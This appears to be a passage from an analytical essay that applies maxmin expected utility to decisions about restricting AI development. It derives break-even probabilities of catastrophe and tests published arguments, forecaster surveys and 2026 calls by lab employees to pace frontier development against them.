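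If the prior set contains every prior, p_max and q_max are both 1. Both options then have a worst-case expected utility of −L, so the maxmin rule ranks them equally. Complete uncertainty therefore supports restriction only if restriction rules out the catastrophe.

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) finds that society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe, even if averting each one would be worth its cost in isolation. A break-even probability for AI alone may therefore mislead a government that must also decide how much to sacrifice to prevent pandemics or nuclear terrorism.

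### What a partial restriction reveals

A government can also choose how much development to allow. Suppose development at scale x, from 0 to 1, yields a benefit of B√x and exposes society to a loss of Lx. Early development then brings the most benefit per unit of exposure. For simplicity, society keeps the benefit even if the catastrophe happens, so the expected value of scale x is B√x − pLx.

Every scale above zero does worst at p_max, so the maxmin chooser maximizes B√x − p_max Lx. If the best scale is between 0 and 1, a little more development must add exactly as much benefit as expected loss. This requires B/(2√x) = p_max L, or

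p_max = B/(2L√x).

| Scale chosen when L = 100B | What it reveals about the upper probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | At most 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 1% |
| 0.0625 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 5% |

The choice of x = 0.25 is informative because the government rejected every nearby scale, both smaller and larger. Preferring it to no development implies that p_max is at most 2 percent, since the government accepts 25B of exposure for a benefit of 0.5B. Preferring it to full development implies that p_max is at least 0.67 percent, since the government gives up 0.5B to avoid 75B of exposure. Comparisons with scales ever closer to 0.25 narrow this range to 1 percent. If the government chooses x = 1, there is no larger scale to reject, so the observer learns only an upper limit on p_max.

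Even from x = 0.25, an observer can infer nothing about the rest of the prior set. A government with priors from 0.01 to 1 percent chooses the same scale as one that is sure the probability is 1 percent. No value of p_max could explain a complete ban in this example, because the first tiny step brings so much benefit relative to its exposure that some development is worthwhile even if p_max is 1. An observer who saw a ban would have to conclude that the benefit curve was wrong. If the curve had a finite slope at zero, a ban would again imply a lower bound on p_max.

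In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) models a graded version of this choice, in which society decides how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a fixed annual risk of causing extinction. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. Society should stop running the AI when this value reaches 10 percent divided by the annual risk. Jones treats the risk as known, while a maxmin chooser would use the highest plausible risk.

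Jones puts the value of a year of life today at 6 years of consumption. If a society never starts the AI, we can therefore infer only that its upper annual risk is at least 10/6 percent, or about 1.7 percent. If it stops after 4.5 years, an observer who knows its risk aversion can calculate the upper risk exactly. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, the value of a year of life has risen to 10 by then, so the implied risk is 1 percent a year. With logarithmic utility, the value has risen only to 6.45, so the implied risk is 1.55 percent.

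The judge Richard Posner proposed a shortcut for inferring the probability of a catastrophe from spending to prevent it, which is to divide annual spending by the loss if the catastrophe happens. Parson (2007) explains the method in *The Big One*, a review of Posner's 2004 book *Catastrophe*. Posner put annual spending on asteroid risks at about $4 million and the damage from a two-kilometre asteroid at $3 quadrillion, which implies an annual probability of about 1 in 800 million. The estimated probability was about 1 in 250,000, so he concluded that society should spend more.

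Parson objects that the shortcut uses total spending, although the best amount to spend depends on what additional spending would achieve. In the example with x = 0.25, dividing the total benefit forgone by the total exposure avoided gives 0.67 percent instead of the correct 1 percent. The error can be much larger. If no available measure would reduce a risk, the best amount to spend on it is zero, however likely the catastrophe. A government that leaves AI unrestricted may therefore believe that catastrophe is likely but restriction is useless. In the earlier formula, q_max would then be close to p_max.

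### Unbounded losses

As L grows relative to B, the break-even probability falls towards zero. If the loss is a million times the benefit, an upper probability of one in a million is enough to justify restriction. If L is infinite, any positive upper probability is enough, and we can infer from the choice only that the government doesn't completely rule out catastrophe.

An infinite loss doesn't fit Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory because their continuity axiom requires the chooser to accept some small enough known chance of catastrophe in exchange for success. Someone who would refuse every such gamble violates the axiom, so the theorem doesn't provide a set of priors from which to find their upper probability of catastrophe.

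When restriction has its own risk, choosing it still implies a lower bound on p_max. As L grows, that bound, (B + q_max L)/(B + L), approaches q_max, so p_max must be at least about as high as q_max. But if L is infinite and both upper probabilities are positive, both options are infinitely bad and the rule can't rank them.

Placing more value on the distant future can raise B as well as L, so it doesn't always lower the threshold. Jones finds that if AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls to zero as discounting of the future disappears, even if AI makes consumption infinite. But if AI also halves mortality and discounting is very low, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because the benefit then includes longer lives for all future generations.

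### Disputed stakes

An observer who doesn't know B and L learns only about a combination of stakes and probability. The condition for choosing a safe restriction is equivalent to

p_max/(1 − p_max) × L/B ≥ 1.

The same restriction is consistent with an upper probability of 50 percent if the loss equals the benefit, or 0.1 percent if the loss is 999 times the benefit. Economic models disagree about the stakes by more than this. Jones compares AI that speeds up growth but may cause immediate extinction with a future without such AI, as do Growiec and Prettner (2025) in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They give extinction a utility of zero, so L is the value of the future without AI, and B is what successful AI would add to it. Bostrom's simplest model instead counts years of life for people alive now, who would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it.

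| Model and assumptions | Break-even probability | L/B |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, years of life | 97% | 0.03 |
| Jones, 10% growth, risk aversion 1.01 | 35% | 1.9 |
| Jones, 10% growth, risk aversion 2 | 4.9% | 19 |
| Jones, 10% growth, risk aversion 2, mortality halved | 29% | 2.4 |
| Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth, risk aversion 1 | 45% | 1.2 |
| Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth, risk aversion 1.5 | 0.28% | 360 |
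| Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth, risk aversion 2 | 0.001% | 87,000 |

The figures from Growiec and Prettner assume a discount rate of 3 percent. The 0.28 percent comes from their table of results; a misplaced decimal point in their text makes it 0.0028 percent. With low risk aversion and very little discounting, the future has infinite value with or without AI, and they report no threshold.

At a risk aversion of 2, the two economic models differ by a factor of several thousand, mainly because the value of life differs between them. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life has zero utility. In their utility function, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. With Jones's figure, Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates would give a threshold of about 8 percent.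 Someone who infers a probability from a decision to restrict AI therefore needs to justify the assumed stakes at least as carefully as the formula.

An observer can avoid the dispute by asking the policymaker about known odds. Since utility reflects how someone ranks gambles with known odds, the highest known risk of catastrophe that the policymaker would accept for the chance of success is B/(B + L). The observer doesn't need to measure B and L separately. A policymaker who would accept a known risk of up to 1 percent but restricts AI has an upper probability of catastrophe of at least 1 percent.

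A person may also restrict AI because they give bad outcomes extra weight even at known odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this from ambiguity aversion. Suppose L = 99B and a person treats a known probability p of catastrophe as if it were √p. They restrict whenever p is at least 0.01 percent, because its square root is at least 1 percent. Their choice to restrict therefore doesn't imply an upper probability of 1 percent. Refusing a known risk of 0.02 percent would show that they give catastrophe extra weight.

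### A partly cautious decision maker

Some decision makers weigh the best case too, like the central planner in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026). If the worst case has weight α and p_min is the lower probability of catastrophe, such a planner chooses a safe restriction only if

αp_max + (1 − α)p_min ≥ B/(B + L).

The left side is never greater than p_max, so restricting still implies that p_max is at least B/(B + L). If p_min is zero, this lower bound is higher. With L = 99B and α = 0.75, for example, it is 1.33 percent. In the graded example with L = 100B, x = 0.25 now implies a weighted average of 1 percent, so p_max could be 1.33 percent if p_min is zero.

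A decision to develop supports weaker inferences about beliefs if the planner may not be fully cautious. When L = 99B, a maxmin chooser who develops must have an upper probability of at most 1 percent. A less cautious planner, with α = 0.1 and p_min = 0, would still develop with an upper probability just under 10 percent. An observer who assumed full caution would wrongly infer that this planner's upper probability was at most 1 percent.

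If restriction has an uncertain risk of its own, even the minimum for p_max can fail. Suppose L = 99B, development has a known 5 percent risk, and the risk under restriction could be anything from 0 to 5 percent. A maxmin chooser develops, because development is worth −4B and restriction could be worth as little as −4.95B. A less cautious planner, with α = 0.75, gives some weight to the possibility that restriction is safe, values it at about −3.7B, and restricts. This planner's upper probability for development is 5 percent, below the 5.95 percent minimum that the same choice would imply for a maxmin chooser.

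## Testing arguments for restricting AI against their implied probabilities

None of the published arguments discussed here applies maxmin expected utility to a stated set of priors. Some compare only worst outcomes, some maximize ordinary expected utility, and some don't depend on a probability. The break-even probability can test an argument only if its author weighs AI's possible benefits against the losses it might cause.

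### The best worst case

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson explicitly uses maximin to defend regulation. He argues that when a new technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify, policymakers may choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome. He concludes that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk, and gives the example of SB 1047, a proposed California law that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of frontier models.

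This is maximin over outcomes, and taken literally it doesn't support his conclusion. Safety requirements may make extinction less likely but don't rule it out, so the rule ranks regulation and no regulation equally.

Maxmin over priors can distinguish between the policies. Suppose the loss from catastrophe is 99 times the benefit of successful AI (L = 99B), and regulation halves the probability of catastrophe but reduces the benefit by a tenth. Expected utility is lowest at the upper probability of catastrophe, with or without regulation. Regulation is therefore better than no regulation if that upper probability is at least about 0.2 percent, while a completely safe ban is better than no regulation only if it is at least 1 percent. Someone who supports light regulation may therefore be relying on a much smaller probability than someone who supports a ban.

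Tokson also cites a survey in which, he writes, most AI experts put the probability of extinction or its equivalent at 10 percent or more. If policymakers accept that figure as their best guess, ordinary expected utility favours regulation in this example, and maximin adds nothing to the case for it.

Sunstein is more reserved about maximin. He imagines a technology that, compared with a ban, might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. Maximin over outcomes requires a ban, but a maxmin expected utility chooser would ban the technology only if the upper probability of the loss were at least 99.5 percent. Sunstein thinks regulators might reasonably reject maximin here if the loss were not very serious. He also grants that an unqualified maximin rule could require regulators to eliminate a terrible harm whose probability they know to be between 0.02 and 0.05 percent. A maxmin expected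 utility chooser with that range would ban the source of the harm only if the loss were at least 1,999 times the benefit.

He advises asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much a society gives up by avoiding it. The answers give rough values for L and B but not for the probability. He offers no rule for the hardest cases, though he considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

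### Pricing the risk

Economists have argued for precaution without using any special rule for uncertainty. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person ($85,000). In his model, if the risk of extinction is 1 percent and spending could eliminate half of it, the optimal amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for a decade, even if future generations count for nothing. Spending nothing is optimal in some scenarios, mainly those where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

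Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They reject one longtermist argument as a guide for democratic governments because it would require them to reduce existential risk even when doing so placed extreme burdens on people alive now.

These are expected-utility arguments, and Jones's is about spending on safety while AI development continues. But the same value of life gives a break-even probability for a restriction. Suppose a restriction costs each American 4 percent of income for ten years, about $34,000 without growth or discounting. Four percent of GDP is roughly what the United States gave up in 2020 to limit Covid-19, which Jones uses as a benchmark. The restriction breaks even at a probability of 0.34 percent if it removes the whole risk, or 0.68 percent if it only halves it.

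The threshold is much higher if restriction means giving up AI's benefits permanently. With risk aversion of 2, Jones's 2023 thresholds were 4.9 percent for AI that only raises growth and 29 percent for AI that also halves mortality. Even if AI made consumption infinite immediately, the 4.9 percent threshold would rise only to 7.1 percent, because utility has an upper limit.

### What forecasters have estimated

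Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the spread of estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The estimates come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training and a strong record in forecasting, spent months trying to persuade one another.

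| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Near 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Suppose a maxmin government takes the middle half of one group's estimates as its range. With the AI experts' range, its upper probability is 12 percent, and it would give up the AI that only raises growth. With the superforecasters' range, its upper probability is 1 percent, and it would keep that AI but still accept the ten-year restriction, whether the restriction removed the risk or halved it. If AI also halved mortality, the government would keep it with either range.

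Jones reports higher numbers from Grace and colleagues' survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median was 10 percent for a question that named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. It was 5 percent for a question about AI advances in general, although that question covers more ways for the catastrophe to happen. The means were above 10 percent. Tokson's claim about a majority of experts fits only the narrower question, since a median of 5 percent means that at least half of the respondents answered 5 percent or less.

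These estimates are a poor match for the probability that a government needs. Forecasters answered in 2022 and 2023, before the AI systems and incidents of 2026. They were also predicting what would happen given any restrictions that governments might adopt, but a break-even calculation requires the probability of catastrophe if governments don't restrict AI, which may be higher. The percentiles measure disagreement between people, so they are a poor substitute for a prior set, which represents what one decision maker can't rule out.

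### The range behind one estimate

A single estimate can also hide a wide range. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts for two other numbers. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence that an event will happen, and *Plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. They might estimate the probability of rolling a star as 1/3 based on those three sides. But only one of the six sides certainly has a star, and up to four could, so Belief is 1/6 and Plausibility is 4/6.

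For the die, Belief and Plausibility are the lower and upper probabilities of a star. Lohn warns that they don't always bound a probability this way, especially when analysts combine the judgments of experts who disagree.

He applies the idea to a study in which people concerned about AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 25 percent and skeptics put it at 0.1 percent. If the concerned group think they have all the relevant evidence, Plausibility is also 25 percent, but if they have almost no evidence either way, it could be 99.7 percent. The skeptics' 0.1 percent is compatible with a Plausibility of 50 percent if they think they lack half the relevant information. A maxmin chooser who used Plausibility as the upper probability might then restrict AI on the skeptics' evidence as well as on the concerned group's.

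The way analysts combine experts matters just as much. Lohn considers two who are 15 and 20 percent confident of catastrophe:

| What the experts' remaining confidence means | Combination rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| They are confident there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| They are confident there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |

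Yager's rule treats conflict between the experts as ignorance, while Dempster's rule distributes it over the other possibilities in proportion to their existing weights. If the break-even probability is 4.9 percent, a government using maxmin expected utility restricts AI in the first two cases but not in the third, even though the experts' confidence in catastrophe is the same in all three.

Lohn expects that high Plausibility may motivate more aggressive policy, but ignorance can also count against restriction. If there is little evidence that a ban would prevent catastrophe, the Plausibility of catastrophe under the ban is also high, and the worst cases with and without the ban move closer together.

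### Justifying a probability to the public

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not act on any of these probabilities, because a state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster could justify a probability by pointing to similar past events or a reliable theory, but neither exists for AI extinction. The only remaining justification is the forecaster's track record, which they argue cannot establish skill at estimating rare events.

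To show why, they imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never reports less than 1 percent. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell from their logarithmic scores that the first forecaster is better, and around a trillion with the Brier score, another common measure. This matters for AI because the break-even probability is below 1 percent for many sets of stakes. A record of good forecasts can't show whether an expert's 1 percent should really be 0.01 percent.

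Tokson replies that experts can estimate the risk in parts, such as the chances that someone builds AI more capable than humans, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it then causes extinction. Each part has some precedent, including past misbehaviour by AI systems and extinctions humans have caused. Splitting the risk up makes an estimate easier to explain, but multiplying uncertain parts widens the range. If each of the three probabilities lies between 10 and 50 percent, their product lies between 0.1 and 12.5 percent, a range that includes many of the thresholds in dispute.

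Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. Such a policy must be better than the status quo even under the prior with the lowest probability of catastrophe. This is close to Bewley's rule, which keeps the status quo unless every prior favours a change. Suppose the probability of catastrophe lies between 0.001 and 12 percent and, given the costs and effects described earlier, regulation is worthwhile only above 0.2 percent. A maxmin government regulates because 12 percent is above this threshold, while a government following Narayanan and Kapoor's advice doesn't because 0.001 percent is below it.

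They defend this asymmetry by placing the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom. But they also claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is a judgment about probability. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, and that policies should help in that case too. This objection doesn't refute the principle about freedom, but they still need separate evidence for their claim that restriction would increase risk.

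### The 2026 proposals to pace development

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatories. They warned of a "real risk" that automated AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing that progress, but they did not ask for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

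The letter contains no probability and no maxmin argument, and its signatories need not agree on either. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind supported having the option because coordination would be hard and would need preparation.

People can want such an option even if they think the risk is too low to justify restriction. Suppose L = 99B and a government is sure that the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 percent, half the break-even level. Developing AI is then worth 0.5B. Now suppose that a clear warning would come before any catastrophe and at no other time, and that the government could then pause safely. Development with this option is worth 0.995B, so the government should be willing to give up almost half the benefit of AI for the ability to pause,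 although it would reject a ban today. The option would be worth less in practice because real warnings would be less reliable. A signature therefore doesn't show that the signer's upper probability exceeds the break-even probability for restriction.

Competition is another reason for acting together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes labs that may need to slow down but would each lose too much by doing so alone. A lab that stops by itself gives up its own benefits and leaves most of the danger in place. A lab's managers could therefore race ahead and support a joint pause without contradicting themselves or changing their estimate of the risk.

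Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a more direct reason for slowing down. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. This sets a safety standard that labs should meet before they continue. To derive a probability from it, we would need to know how much risk he would accept once a lab had met that standard.

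### Avoiding one uncertainty by gambling on another

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants much stronger action on AI than the July letter requested, yet he rejects maxmin expected utility. He objects that the rule guards against one kind of uncertainty but accepts any gamble on the rest that raises the average payoff. In one of his examples, a person faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must choose between a bet that loses $1,000 ninety-nine times in a hundred and one that is certain to pay either $2 or $10. The rule assumes the worse box. The odds within that box are known, and a rare large prize gives the risky bet the higher average, so the rule selects it.

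The same can happen with AI. Suppose restriction carries a known 5 percent risk of catastrophe, while the risk from development lies somewhere between 0 and 6 percent. With L = 99B, restriction is worth −4.95B and development is worth −5B at worst, so a maxmin government restricts, accepting a known 5 percent risk to avoid one that might be zero. Someone whose best guess for the risk from development is 3 percent would value development at −2B and think the government reckless.

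Soares thinks caution belongs in the utilities. If losing $1,000 hurts more than the average suggests, its utility should reflect that. A defender of maxmin can accept this, since maxmin also uses utilities that include attitudes to known risks. But adjusting utilities can't explain Ellsberg's choices, where every bet has the same two prizes. The dispute is therefore over whether those choices are reasonable, and the AI example shows what can be lost by treating them as a guide.

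Soares also imagines a tennis match that is already over. A person who reasons that the probability that a particular player won must be either 0 or 1, and includes both in the prior set, will refuse to bet on either player even at a billion to one. Someone could make the same mistake about AI by reasoning that advanced systems either will or won't be controllable, so the probability of catastrophe might be 1. A maxmin chooser would then accept a safe ban whatever the stakes. To avoid this mistake, the prior set should include only probabilities that fit the evidence. For example, nobody who knows the contents of Ellsberg's urn gives black a probability above 2/3, even though the ball is either black or not.

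Soares's own case for restriction doesn't require ambiguity aversion. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20 percent or a 90 percent or higher chance of destroying civilization. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge collapsing, Soares argues, the authorities would close it immediately. A 2 percent chance of collapse would be enough to close the bridge, so the decision doesn't depend on using the worst estimate. The same argument works for AI if the break-even probability is below 2 percent and restriction is safe. If the break-even probability is Jones's 4.9 percent, the most optimistic experts' estimates wouldn't justify restriction.

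### Listing the harms of restriction

Another objection is that restricting AI has worst cases too. A paper from the American Enterprise Institute calls for evaluating the worst-case scenarios of both releasing and not releasing an AI application, including the benefits people would miss if it were not released.

Maxmin already includes those lost benefits, as the utility B of successful development. Counting them again as a harm of restriction means using a different rule, *minimax regret*, which minimizes the largest amount by which a choice could fall short of the best available one. Suppose restriction is safe and nobody can put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. Maximin then favors restriction however great the benefits of AI. Minimax regret favors it only if L is greater than B, because restriction can fall short of the best choice by at most B, and development by at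 most L.

Harms that restriction might actually cause are a more serious problem for maximin over outcomes. Suppose enforcing a worldwide ban could lead to a permanent tyranny that the chooser considers twice as bad as extinction. Once the chooser lists that state, restriction's worst outcome is worse than development's, and the rule switches to development even if the tyranny is extremely unlikely. An advocate on either side can reverse the verdict by thinking of a worse outcome for the other option.

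Maxmin over priors is harder to reverse in this way because the new harm must have a substantial probability to change the choice. With L = 99B and an upper probability of catastrophe of 5 percent, development is worth −4B at worst. The possible tyranny makes restriction worse than development only if the upper probability of tyranny is above about 2 percent. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic helps for the same reason, as long as the chooser applies it equally to the dangers of AI and of controlling it. Neither rule protects against a harm that nobody has listed.

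### Consent

Some people would restrict AI even if its expected benefits outweighed its risks, because those exposed to the danger haven't agreed to it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI argues, in a statement Mowshowitz reproduces, that democratic processes rather than individual labs should determine the pace of progress. Someone who holds this view could oppose a lab's plans whether the probability of catastrophe was 10 percent or 0.1 percent, so we can't infer their upper probability from a break-even calculation.

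Narayanan and Kapoor's principle uses a similar idea for the opposite purpose. They ask governments to justify restrictions to the people who lose freedom, while in Wolfe's position, labs should answer to the people who bear the risk. Whether governments or labs need permission is a question about rights, which a better forecast would not answer.

People who accept the same probability may still have good reasons to disagree about a risk, and a single value of L/B doesn't reflect this. Jones points out that extra consumption matters more to poorer people, so they should be more willing to accept risk for growth. In his model with risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption. This person would accept an annual extinction risk of up to 4 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the average American, to run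 the AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year.

A rule based on consent has to allow some risks, because driving a car or running a factory also endangers people who never agreed to it. Its supporters therefore need to decide how large a risk a lab may impose without asking. That limit may differ from the break-even probability, because it depends on what people owe one another as well as on how much they stand to gain.
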